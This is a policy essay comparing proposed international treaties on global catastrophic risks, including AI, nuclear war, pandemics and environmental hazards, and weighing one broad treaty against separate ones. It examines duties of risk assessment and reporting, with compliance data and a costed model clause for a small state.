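Julian Cribb, an Australian science writer, has promoted the broadest of the proposals on behalf of the Council for the Human Future. In *We need an Earth System Treaty to save civilisation*, he argues that ten threats are making one another worse and that no existing or proposed treaty covers them all. The threats are climate change, environmental decline, global chemical poisoning, overpopulation, food insecurity, nuclear weapons, scarce resources, pandemics, dangerous new technology and misinformation. Cribb attributes all ten to human activity, so the treaty would not deal with asteroids or volcanoes.

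Cribb lists fourteen things that the treaty should contain. They include a universal ban on nuclear weapons, an end to waste and chemical pollution, a plan to feed everyone from renewable sources, and a plan to reduce the human population voluntarily to a sustainable level. He also wants a Global Technology Convention to oversee new technologies, a World Truth Commission to expose disinformation, and an "Earth Standard Currency". The treaty would incorporate all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and all 16 principles of the Earth Charter, a declaration of shared values. Neither text is currently binding. Cribb does not explain what powers the new institutions would have or how states would vote in them.

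States would negotiate, sign and ratify the treaty through the UN. Individuals, companies and other organisations could then sign it too, which Cribb regards as its most radical feature. In the interview *The Earth System Treaty*, he calls this the first true act of global democracy. He expects that if enough people sign, politicians everywhere will have to pay attention, and that even people under authoritarian governments will gain a voice.

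These signatures would have very little legal effect, because no number of them can replace ratification by a state. They would work as a petition, perhaps a powerful one. But if people can sign only after governments have settled the text, the petition would come too late to start the negotiations or influence what the treaty requires, though it could still put pressure on governments to ratify.

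Cribb notes that a single country could propose the treaty at the UN, and he ends his appeal by asking whether any country is willing to do so.

### Narrower and newer proposals

Some proposals cover several environmental dangers but no others. In 2009, 29 scientists led by Johan Rockström identified nine processes that keep the Earth in the fairly stable condition of the past 11,700 years, and tried to define how far people could safely disturb them. They called these limits planetary boundaries. Fernández Fernández and Malwé (2019), in *The emergence of the ‘planetary boundaries’ concept in international environmental law*, propose a framework convention to bring the boundaries into international law. The concept had already entered European Union legislation and documents prepared for the UN Secretary-General, but not the legal texts of the UN's own organs. The boundaries would suit a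 framework convention because each could have its own protocol and scientists could revise the limits as they learned more.

The Global Governance Forum's *Climate and the Earth System* goes much further and proposes changing the UN itself. The forum's draft for a second UN Charter includes an Earth System Council, which would take over the work of the UN Environment Assembly and answer to the General Assembly and a new parliamentary assembly. According to the forum's *Governing the Planet*, the response since the draft appeared in 2024 has been overwhelmingly positive. But adoption depends on governments, since any amendment to the present Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

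Others have proposed framework conventions for AI alone. Villalobos and Maas examined the idea. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues developed a version in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, outlined a treaty against the loss of human control over AI, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, it said that it might next address other large risks, including extreme inequality, mass unemployment and climate change, "perhaps in a framework convention proposal". It has not yet made such a proposal.

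In February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill also proposed a "convention", by which he meant a meeting. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests that the United States promise to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once a panel of experts judges that AI is about to speed up technological progress enormously. During that month, the United States would convene talks on a series of treaties, covering subjects such as limits on AI, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

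Unlike a framework convention, MacAskill's plan would give states a deadline for agreeing on the detailed rules. This might make them negotiate with more urgency, but a month is very short. The climate negotiators needed more than a year to agree on a treaty without binding limits on emissions. MacAskill expects that states would do much of the work beforehand and could extend the talks, and that AI would help with the drafting. He offered the plan as a rough sketch and does not currently intend to develop it further.

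### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Hazards | Main duties | Institutions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's model treaty, 2013 | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI; others later | Precautionary measures; rules for scientists, laboratories and publication; reporting | Expert regulator; national or international courts; public forum | Detailed recommendations, no draft articles |
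| Kohler's agreement, 2020 | Any existential risk voted "urgent" | Counter the risk at home; seek help if unable to | Expert panel or vote of the parties | Outline in an essay |
| Regulatory Institute's Convention on Existential Risks | Any existential risk, including new ones | Accept more intrusive international measures than under ordinary treaties | Surveillance that extends to the oceans | Preliminary draft in search of a sponsor |
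| Earth System Treaty (Cribb and the Council for the Human Future), early 2020s | Ten threats caused by people | Ban nuclear weapons; end pollution and waste; carry out plans on climate, food, population and pandemics | Technology convention; truth commission; world currency | List of contents; no state sponsor named |
| Planetary boundaries convention (Fernández Fernández and Malwé), 2019 | Nine environmental processes | Bring the boundaries into international law | Framework convention | Academic proposal |
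| Earth System Council (Global Governance Forum), 2024 | Environmental crises | Follow new environmental law | Council within a reformed UN | Draft charter |
| AI framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues), 2024 | AI | General duties first, details in protocols | Framework convention | Think-tank proposal |
| Intelligence explosion convention (MacAskill), 2026 | AI and the technologies it might produce | Pause AI development and negotiate | One-month meeting; expert panel to trigger it | Sketch |

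Of these proposals, only the planetary boundaries convention and the AI convention are framework conventions in the strict sense, meaning that they begin with assessment and reporting and leave limits on conduct to protocols. Each covers a single field, so none of the proposals that span very different hazards takes this form.

Wilson's treaty would have a strong regulator from the start. Kohler's agreement is short and general, like a framework, but it could work without protocols. Once a vote had identified an urgent risk, every party would have to act and could be compelled to if it refused. The Regulatory Institute's draft emphasizes intrusive measures, which makes it closer to these two than to the ozone or climate convention.

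The Earth System Treaty would be easier to turn into a framework convention, because most of its contents are plans that have not been written yet. States could agree on the aims first and put each plan in a protocol. But Cribb wants states to address all ten threats together, and protocols would let each government choose which threats to address.

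## One treaty for all hazards, or one for each

Almost nobody has worked out in detail a thin treaty covering all hazards, but arguments for a single treaty are easier to find. The Regulatory Institute gives most of them in support of its draft convention. Proponents argue that new dangers appear faster than states can negotiate treaties, that existing treaties leave gaps, and that some dangers combine in ways that neither of two separate treaties covers. They also argue that common arrangements would be more efficient, since many protective measures work against several hazards, and that governments may concede more when survival is at stake. These claims are largely independent, and they do not all support the same kind of treaty.

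### The case for breadth

Speed matters most for new technology. In *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, Kenneth Abbott (2011) points out that the two main ways of making international law are both slow, because custom builds up from what states do and treaties take long and costly negotiations. Abbott, who had earlier co-written the proposal for a convention on nanotechnology, suggested one framework agreement for every emerging technology, including those that nobody had yet thought of. States would promise to assess new technologies early, share what they learned and warn one another of regulations that might have harmful effects abroad. They would add protocols on single fields, such as synthetic biology, once they knew enough.

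Abbott thought direct international regulation was unrealistic, because the world has no legislature and no regulator with real power over companies. His plan is therefore much more modest than Wilson's, and it comes closest of all the proposals to a thin treaty across several hazards. But it leaves out nuclear war and natural disasters, and covers ordinary safety and ethical problems as well as catastrophes.

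A general treaty would contain no rules on a danger that nobody foresaw, so states would still have to negotiate them, which is usually the slow part. But they would save the time it takes to set up institutions. The climate convention took 18 months to negotiate and almost two more years to enter into force, so an existing framework might save about three years. That could matter a great deal with a technology that develops as fast as AI, but it would not help much if governments then spent a decade arguing about limits.

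A broad treaty would fill only some of the gaps in existing law. It could cover neglected hazards such as volcanoes with little difficulty, because no government has much reason to oppose common alert levels for them. Inspections for biological weapons would be harder to agree on, because states have already tried and failed to do so and would raise the same objections to a new treaty.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give an example of combined dangers in which someone uses advanced AI and biotechnology to design a new pathogen and start a pandemic. An AI treaty, the biological weapons ban and the International Health Regulations could each cover part of this. The Regulatory Institute worries that some such cases will not clearly fall under any treaty. But the weapons ban applies to a biological weapon regardless of how it was designed, and parties can extend a treaty when they want to, as those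 to the Montreal Protocol did when they added HFCs to protect the climate. Combined dangers are a better argument for joint assessment than for joint rules. If AI specialists and health specialists each study only their own half of the problem, both may find it tolerable, and nobody is responsible for assessing the whole.

One argument for a single treaty is that some measures protect against several hazards. Food reserves, for example, would help after an asteroid impact, a large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Suppose a reserve costs 10 units and is worth 4 units as protection against each of these hazards. Three treaty bodies that each considered only one hazard would all reject it, but a body responsible for all three would buy it because it is worth 12 units in total.

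But measures to prevent different catastrophes overlap much less than measures to prepare for them. Laboratory inspections, for example, do nothing about asteroids. So this argument supports a broad treaty on preparation and recovery, but gives little support to a broad treaty on prevention.

The claim that governments will concede more when survival is at stake fits the record worst. Nuclear war threatens survival about as plainly as anything does, yet the nuclear powers have kept both their arsenals and their vetoes. The Regulatory Institute could point out that states accepted intrusive inspections under the chemical weapons ban, but by then most armed forces could do without chemical weapons. Governments seem to concede most when they lose little of military value, and the greatest dangers often come from things they value highly.

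### Why hazards call for different kinds of cooperation

The main objection to a single treaty is that governments do not have the same reasons to cooperate on every hazard. The economist Scott Barrett explains this in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) with examples that include asteroids, polio and climate change. Protection from a global catastrophe is usually a public good, meaning that people can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can withhold it from those who refuse to pay. Governments are therefore tempted to let others provide it.

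The strength of this temptation depends on how countries' efforts combine. In a weakest-link problem, everyone is only as safe as the country that does least. In a total-effort problem, safety depends on the sum of all contributions. In a single-best-effort problem, one country can do the whole job. The table shows the result in each case for three countries that make efforts of 1, 5 and 9.

| Problem | Example | What protection depends on | Level of protection | If the weakest country adds 1 |
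|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Eradicating a pathogen | The lowest effort | 1 | 2 |
| Total effort | Cutting emissions | The sum of efforts | 15 | 16 |
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | The highest effort | 9 | 9 |

Giving the weakest country a little help doubles everyone's protection against the pathogen, adds slightly to the effort on emissions, and does nothing about the asteroid. Real cases are more complicated, but the example shows why a treaty might fund work on the three hazards very differently.

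*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article from the research organisation Resources for the Future, discusses the same three cases. Smallpox was killing more than a million people a year when the eradication campaign began. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. But the campaign depended on every country, and Somalia's government fell in 1991. According to the article, the world probably could not have eradicated smallpox after that.

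Emissions are harder, because a country gains by not cutting its own even when all the others cut theirs. When Resources published the article, shortly after the Bali climate conference of 2007, neither the United States nor China caused more than a quarter of the problem, so neither could solve it alone. If only a few countries act, industries that emit a lot of carbon may also move to countries that don't. A climate treaty therefore needs wide membership, reasons to comply and deep cuts together. Canada, for example, had joined the Kyoto Protocol but was exceeding its limits by over 30 per cent.

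*Resources* is much more optimistic about an asteroid, because the impact would be so terrible that a single country would pay to deflect it even if nobody else helped. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, is more cautious. Several countries might be able to pay, and each country's leaders would prefer that another paid, so without coordination the world may get less of this protection than it needs. A deflection that fell short could also move the point of impact from one country to another, and the countries along that path would want a say in a mission they could not carry out themselves.

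One set of rules would fit these problems badly. Penalties might make a rich country cut its emissions, but they would not help a poor one that cannot afford to monitor disease. Giving every state an equal vote makes sense when any state can let a pathogen escape, but less sense when two or three space agencies would do all the work.

Protocols would meet much of this objection. Each could have its own voting rule, fund and conditions for entering into force, as the Montreal Protocol does. Separate treaties for each hazard would not avoid the difficulty, because a single hazard can involve more than one kind of problem. Eradicating a pathogen requires every country to succeed, but one laboratory can invent the vaccine. One reckless AI developer might cause a disaster, while one careful developer might find a safety method that everybody could use.

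However, if states put everything that depends on incentives into protocols, the common treaty will contain little besides duties to assess, report and meet. Barrett's distinction is therefore a strong objection to a broad treaty with strong common rules, such as Cribb's, but a much weaker objection to one with few common rules.

Even a thin treaty would need an organisation to host it, and covering many hazards makes the host harder to choose. Abbott wanted a host whose members were roughly the states the treaty needed. For emerging technology he leaned towards the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members included most of the leading research countries. The OECD would be a poor choice for pandemics, because the countries outside it might be the least able to control an outbreak. In a broad conference, a dispute over one hazard could also hold up work on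 the others. For example, a government that wanted progress on nuclear disarmament might block the budget for everything else until it got some.

### Deciding which risks count

Unlike a treaty on a single hazard, which can name its subject in the title, a cross-hazard convention needs some way to decide which hazards it covers, such as a numerical threshold, a list in an annex or a vote.

Death thresholds for a catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than 80, although a threshold looks like the most objective option. More than 8 billion people are alive today, so a catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of them would kill over 800 million. The older usage that Wilson follows sets the threshold somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, a thousandfold range. Even 10 million people are now only about 0.12 per cent of humanity.

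COVID-19 falls far short of the higher threshold. Whether it meets the lower one depends on how deaths are counted. Governments officially reported about 7 million, which is too few, but WHO estimated nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, which is enough. A treaty also has to deal with what could happen, and a worse pandemic could plausibly kill 800 million people. Its drafters would therefore have to specify whether the threshold applies to a particular outbreak or to pandemics in general, and how likely the worst outcome must be.

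A regional nuclear war is a closer case. If a war between two countries killed 50 million people outright, the toll would be five times the lower threshold but only about 6 per cent of the higher one. Hunger would have to kill another 750 million or more for the war to meet the higher threshold. The number of deaths from hunger would depend on how much smoke the fires produced, how long it stayed in the atmosphere and whether countries with spare food kept exporting it. The treaty's coverage would then depend on the assumptions in a climate model, which nuclear-armed states would have strong reason to dispute.

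A numerical threshold is even harder to apply to advanced AI, because there is no past catastrophe to count and no agreed model of a future one. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the dispute among experts. Some warn of human extinction, while others think the alarm is exaggerated and distracts from existing problems, such as discriminatory algorithms and deepfakes. Under a numerical threshold, experts would have to settle this dispute before anyone knew whether the treaty applied to AI.

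Listing the hazards in an annex would avoid the need to count deaths. If the annex included pandemics, COVID-19 would be covered from the first case, whatever the final number of deaths. The parties could list AI without agreeing on how dangerous it is, but they would still have to agree to list it, and nuclear-armed states could refuse to join a treaty that listed nuclear war. States also cannot list dangers they don't yet know about, which are one of the main reasons for wanting a general treaty, so they would need an easy way to add to the list. The ozone convention has a quick procedure for annexes, but it is limited to scientific, technical and administrative matters, and some governments would surely say that listing AI falls outside those limits.

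Voting on which hazards to cover, as in Kohler's plan, is the best way to deal with unexpected hazards, but it leaves governments knowing the least about what they are agreeing to when they join. Experts can decide fairly quickly if they have data. WHO's emergency committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 23 January 2020 but recommended declaring an emergency a week later. On AI, the experts' decision might depend mostly on who sat on the panel. If the parties voted instead, a majority would probably include nuclear war, since most states have no nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers could foresee this and decide not to join.

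How much the choice matters depends on what coverage requires of states. If they only have to assess a hazard and report on it, they can accept a broad list, because including a minor hazard adds only a few reports. If coverage leads to restrictions, they will fight over every entry. For a treaty limited to assessment and reporting, an annex naming the obvious hazards would probably be enough, together with an expert panel that could propose new ones for study. The panel could use the thresholds as guidance without being bound by them.

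### Treaties for one hazard

The alternative is a separate framework convention for each hazard. In 2006, Abbott and colleagues first published their proposal for one on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. The convention would impose few duties at first. Governments would report on what they were doing, a scientific committee would regularly assess the risks, and working groups would look at areas such as food, medicine and the workplace. Governments would also negotiate minimum standards for the voluntary industry safety programmes that several countries were already considering.

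They expected nanotechnology to be easier to regulate than emissions because there were few established practices to disrupt, there was no past damage to argue over, and governments broadly agreed that they wanted the technology to be safe and useful. When Abbott and colleagues published a version of the proposal in 2008, the commentators Lynn Bergeson and David Rejeski saw its appeal, but Bergeson questioned whether the time was right for the effort it would take, and Rejeski wondered whether competition would get in the way. States have never negotiated such a convention. Because there was no obvious harm, few people had a strong reason to oppose a treaty or to demand one.

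The proposal also shows the risk of choosing one hazard in advance. In 2006 nanotechnology seemed a natural subject for a new treaty, but governments now worry much more about AI. If states had adopted the convention, they would have an assessment committee and a regular conference for a technology that turned out to be less urgent. The broader agreement that Abbott proposed in 2011 would have let them use the same institutions for AI.

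CIGI's 2024 proposal, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, is limited to AI but covers many subjects within it. Its framework convention aims to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about AI's future. Possible protocols cover subjects such as access to AI, manipulation, military uses and the concentration of power. This range could make bargaining easier. A country that is not developing advanced AI has little to gain from a treaty that only restricts the technology, but it might join one that also promised a share of the income from AI.

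The convention itself would be mostly aims, principles and procedures. The demanding rules are in a proposed protocol on public safety and security, which could sort AI systems into four tiers:

- low-risk systems, which need no international rules
- higher-risk systems, which need a licence based on common safety standards
- very high-risk systems, which only a joint international laboratory may develop and run
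- systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity, which nobody may develop until there are sufficient safety measures.

The protocol could also set up a council to make political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance and a way to settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt it first, but it should eventually apply to all, since dangerous development could otherwise continue in countries outside it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the convention and at least one protocol as soon as possible. They keep the framework convention form but drop most of the waiting that Bodansky's theory recommends, because they think AI might not allow time for it.

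States have adopted only one framework convention on AI, the Council of Europe's (2024). Its preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. Parties must apply its rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

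Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, used interviews to reconstruct how the negotiators arrived at these terms. Many European governments preferred a flexible text with many members to an ambitious one with few. They could accept a flexible text because the European Union's AI Act would regulate their companies anyway. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, refused to accept binding rules on private companies and largely got its way. American officials did want the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, and the Americans gave in.

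Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the organisation where states negotiated the convention also affected its scope. A human rights organisation was always likely to treat AI mainly as a threat to human rights. The scope of a convention on extreme risks would likewise be influenced by the organisation that hosted it.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member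 states.

Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, but the conference of the parties, which would interpret the text and monitor how governments apply it, has not started work.

A treaty limited to one hazard can evidently still be slow to gain ratifications. These negotiators had a single technology to cover, a fairly like-minded group of states and flexible duties, yet the convention had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature. They reached agreement partly by leaving out defence and national security, where some of the most dangerous uses of AI are likely to be. Governments would probably want the same exclusions in a cross-hazard convention, which would also have to deal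 with nuclear and biological weapons.

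## Duties to assess risks and report on them

Governments that refuse any limit on their defence programmes may still agree to describe the dangers they face and what they are doing about them. A thin treaty covering all hazards would consist mainly of duties like these. Six such duties are fairly obvious, and states have already accepted each of them, or something close to it, in an agreement on a narrower subject.

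| Duty | Model clause | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Assess national risks periodically | Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 14 | Requires "comprehensive and systematic" safety assessments throughout a nuclear plant's life, but sets no method or interval |
| Report on measures taken | Convention Against Torture, Article 19 | Fixes the dates (within a year of joining, then every four years) but leaves the content fairly open |
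| Give notice of dangerous events | International Health Regulations, Article 6 | Sets a limit of 24 hours and a test for which events count |
| Share data | Montreal Protocol, Article 7 | Names the chemicals, the figures and the yearly deadline |
| Name a national authority | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Requires one act that anyone can check, but leaves staff and powers to the state |
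| Undergo peer review | Paris Agreement, Article 13 | Makes expert review and a session with other parties compulsory, without penalties |

The International Health Regulations set a precise duty to report. A government must assess whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A treaty covering many hazards would need a comparable test for each one, because governments could otherwise interpret a term like "dangerous event" very differently.

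The duty to assess has the weakest precedent, because the nuclear convention covers individual power plants, not whole countries. European Union law comes closer, since it obliges member states to assess their disaster risks and send the European Commission a summary every three years. But a government could report only on floods and forest fires, so a treaty on catastrophes would have to list the extreme hazards that every assessment must cover. The UN's draft disaster convention would also oblige states to reduce their risks.

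### How many states report now

Three existing reporting systems give some idea of how many states would comply. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report every two years on their emissions and progress towards their pledges. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention file yearly declarations about their laboratories and related matters. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the UN Security Council ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and asked them to report on how they were doing so.

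The Paris counts below come from UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) and UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026). The Resolution 1540 count comes from the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), and the biological weapons count comes from a UN background paper, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

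| System | Is the report compulsory? | Latest count | If a state does not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first report: most countries | Yes | 105 of 119 (88%), July 2026 | A committee opens a case, sends letters and offers help |
| Paris Agreement, first report: least developed countries and small island states | No | 27 of about 75 (36%), May 2026 | No case, because the report is optional |
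| Biological Weapons Convention, yearly declaration | By political agreement, not by treaty | 108 of 189 (57%), September 2025 | Its name is missing from a public list |
| Resolution 1540, first report | States are "called upon" to report | 185 of 193 (96%), November 2025 | Letters, meetings and offers of help |

The two Paris rows suggest that a legal duty increases reporting. The effect is probably smaller than it appears, because the countries without that duty also have the fewest officials to write reports.

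The first biennial transparency reports under the Paris Agreement were due at the end of 2024. According to the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), those that had arrived by mid-April 2025 covered about 75 per cent of the world's 2020 emissions. The compliance committee, which describes itself as non-punitive, opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing pledges and missing reports. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the number of countries with a compulsory report outstanding fell from 28 to 15. The committee's letters may have helped, although some countries would perhaps have filed late without them. A country that is more than a year late must still attend a review session with the other parties, even if it has filed nothing.

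Reviewing the reports takes longer than collecting them. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports that 50 expert reviews in 2024 and 2025 needed more than 300 experts. UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) says that a record 37 countries presented their reports at the June 2026 session. Another 37 were due to present in November, which would leave 108 still to present. At two sessions a year and 37 countries a session, the first round will last until mid-2028, about 18 months after the second reports are due. A treaty on many hazards would have more to review, so it would need less frequent or shorter reports.

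The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed at a conference in 1986 to make annual declarations, because the treaty contained no way of checking compliance. By 15 April each year, they should describe their high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, policy on publishing research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Participation has grown slowly, from 106 declarations in 2023 to 113 in 2024.

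The quality of the declarations is a bigger problem. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues point to doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and find that hardly anyone analyses them. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM statistics*, the public can read a declaration only if the state that filed it agrees. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report from the talks in Geneva, describes broad agreement that the declarations are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. Asking for more detail might reduce the number of declarations, while simpler forms might make them less useful. Japan has promoted a compromise in which a state starts with the forms it can complete and adds the others later.

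Changing the forms requires consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how the parties were still negotiating over the forms in August 2026, with Russia pressing the others to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad.

**Resolution 1540.** The 96 per cent counts every state that has reported at least once since 2004, so it does not show that states report regularly. The 1540 Committee's earlier *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) gives a total of 539 reports, of which 185 were first reports, leaving fewer than two updates per state in 21 years. Lao PDR (2025), for example, was submitting only its third report. Between March 2024 and August 2025, only two states sent additional information.

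The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* also let each state decide the format and contents of its report. The committee relies on a group of experts that should have nine members but had six in March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026). The UK Government's *The UK reaffirms its commitment to working with all Council members* (2025) says that objections from some committee members were keeping these experts from doing their job. States have been more willing to name a contact point, and 157 had done so by March 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

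States do not always file yearly reports, even when a treaty legally requires them. The Arms Trade Treaty obliges its parties to report their weapons imports and exports by 31 May each year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) found that 61 per cent of the 115 states required to report had done so by late August 2026, barely more than the share that voluntarily file the biological declarations. A new treaty could probably get nearly every party to report once, but getting a useful report every few years would be much harder.

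### Whether reporting changes what states do

The best evidence on this comes from human rights treaties. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, set out four ways in which reporting might improve a government's conduct:

- Officials come to accept the treaty's standards through repeated discussions with experts and other governments.
- Ministries learn to collect data and discover their own gaps.
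- Campaigners, journalists and legislators use the process to demand reforms.
- Courts and other bodies draw on the experts' conclusions when they interpret the law.

Creamer and Simmons documented these processes across several treaties but did not test whether any of them caused an improvement. Their estimate of the effect comes from their earlier paper on the Convention Against Torture, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). Under that convention, a committee of independent experts reads each state's report, questions its officials and publishes recommendations. The paper covers 154 parties from 1988 to 2014. It measures, in standard deviations, how well each party protected people from torture, killings and disappearances two years after a review.

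Countries that report may differ from those that don't, so comparing them directly could mislead. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each country was to undergo review in a given year, based on its wealth, population, political institutions, past conduct and previous reviews. They then gave more weight to countries whose actual review history was unlikely given those factors. This weighting makes the reviewed and unreviewed groups more alike, at least on the factors they could measure.

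One additional cycle of reporting and review raised a country's score by about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the military and police leadership. But a single review, considered apart from a country's history of reviews, had an effect of only 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the analysis, indistinguishable from it. Any benefit therefore seems to build up over repeated reviews.

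The method cannot adjust for unmeasured factors, such as a government's real willingness to reform. By the researchers' own check, an unmeasured advantage of only a little over 0.1 for reporting countries would make the result no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Many states also report late or never. At the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 parties had not filed their first report, and another 37 had a later one overdue. Autocracies do report, but they often whitewash their record.

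Reporting may have less effect under a treaty on catastrophic risk than under the torture convention. Torture has victims, lawyers and well-known campaign groups, and the committee typically received more than five alternative accounts for each government's report, whereas few countries have a campaign group for a risk such as volcanic winter. The effect of the reports would also be harder to measure. Researchers can track torture from year to year, but they could not count the catastrophes that reporting had prevented, so they would have to track preparations such as food reserves and laboratory inspections.

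The effect on officials might carry over better. CBW Events notes that to complete a biological declaration, a government must check that it knows about all the relevant work on its territory, and ministries that rarely discuss biological weapons with each other must do so. This benefit does not depend on publicity, but a government that copies last year's answers will not get it.

Someone also has to read the reports. The UN began asking governments for voluntary human rights reports in 1947, received few and gave up after five years. When it tried again in 1956, half of its members replied in the first round and over 80 per cent in the second. But the responsible body reviewed the reports only superficially, and Creamer and Simmons recount that the exercise achieved little. After another change in 1965, the reports went to a subcommission that generally did not read them. For a thin treaty,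 a small staff of competent reviewers may therefore matter more than a high submission rate.

### A model clause applied to one state

A clause with all six duties could be quite short:

1. Each party shall name a national authority that other parties can reach at any hour.
2. Every four years, each party shall assess how the hazards listed in the annex could arise in its territory or harm its people, and shall report on the measures it has taken.
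3. Each year, each party shall declare its maximum-containment laboratories and any other facilities listed in the annex.
4. Each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of finding that an event on its territory could cause serious harm abroad.
5. A party may withhold details that would endanger its security or help someone to cause harm, but shall state what kind of information it has withheld and why.
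6. Experts from other parties shall review each four-yearly report. A party with few resources may complete its first report in stages, and a common fund shall pay for help.

Suppose a country of 8 million people has one maximum-containment laboratory, which foreign donors built for research on haemorrhagic fevers. Its biosafety office has two staff. The table shows what the country might disclose and withhold, and gives assumed figures for the work over four years.

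| Duty | Discloses | Withholds | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | The biosafety office, its legal powers and a 24-hour number | Nothing important | 220 |
| Risk assessment | The likely course of a laboratory leak, a pandemic or a failed world harvest | Weak points in the laboratory's security | 200 |
| Report on measures | Laws, inspections, emergency drills and stocks of food and medicine | Police and army response plans | 60 |
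| Notice of events | Any escape or staff infection that could spread abroad | Patients' names | 20 |
| Yearly data | The laboratory's name, address, funders, size and types of pathogen | Floor plans, guard rotas and the freezer that holds each strain | 60 |
| Peer review | Written answers to the reviewers | Documents that reviewers may read only on site | 40 |

The total is 600 working days, which would cost $60,000 at an assumed $100 a day. Workshops, an outside specialist and travel might add $140,000, for a total of $200,000 over four years, or $50,000 a year. Even three times as much would be small compared with the cost of running such a laboratory, usually millions of dollars a year.

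The example's figure of 200 working days for the risk assessment seems plausible when compared with a real case. In April 2026 Costa Rica held a two-day workshop, with German funding, on its plan for carrying out Resolution 1540. UNODA reports that more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions took part. If they all stayed for both days, the workshop used over 80 working days. Two such workshops would take about 160 days, leaving 40 for research and drafting.

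The main constraint is staff time, because the work in the example takes 150 days a year, about a third of what two full-time officials can work. If the biosafety office did everything itself, it would have much less time to inspect the laboratory, and the treaty could make the country less safe. The help described in paragraph 6 is therefore essential for a country like this one. There is demand for such help, as 11 states have asked the 1540 Committee for direct assistance with their reports or action plans.

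The country's neighbours would learn that the laboratory exists, what kind of work it does and whom to call after an accident. They would still have to rely on the government's own account for most of this, because the clause allows reviewers to ask questions and read papers, but not to inspect the laboratory without an invitation.

### Secrets, unprecedented events and misuse

Nuclear-armed states would use paragraph 5 heavily. They already report unevenly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and BASIC (2026), a nuclear policy think tank, has analysed how their submissions to the 2022 review conference differed. Even the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents lets states choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Declarations of chemical weapons are a poor precedent for nuclear reporting because they cover weapons that states have agreed to destroy.

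A treaty could avoid part of the problem by having states report on their vulnerability instead of their weapons. A nuclear-armed government can say how many months its food stocks would last in a nuclear winter without revealing anything about its warheads. This estimate would help its own population and the countries that buy its grain. But it would not make war less likely, and some governments treat even their food reserves as secret.

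Probabilities are a problem for every state, because many of these events have never happened. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, and 77 years have since passed without a nuclear war. If the yearly probability *p* had been constant, the chance of such a run would be:

*(1 − p)⁷⁷*

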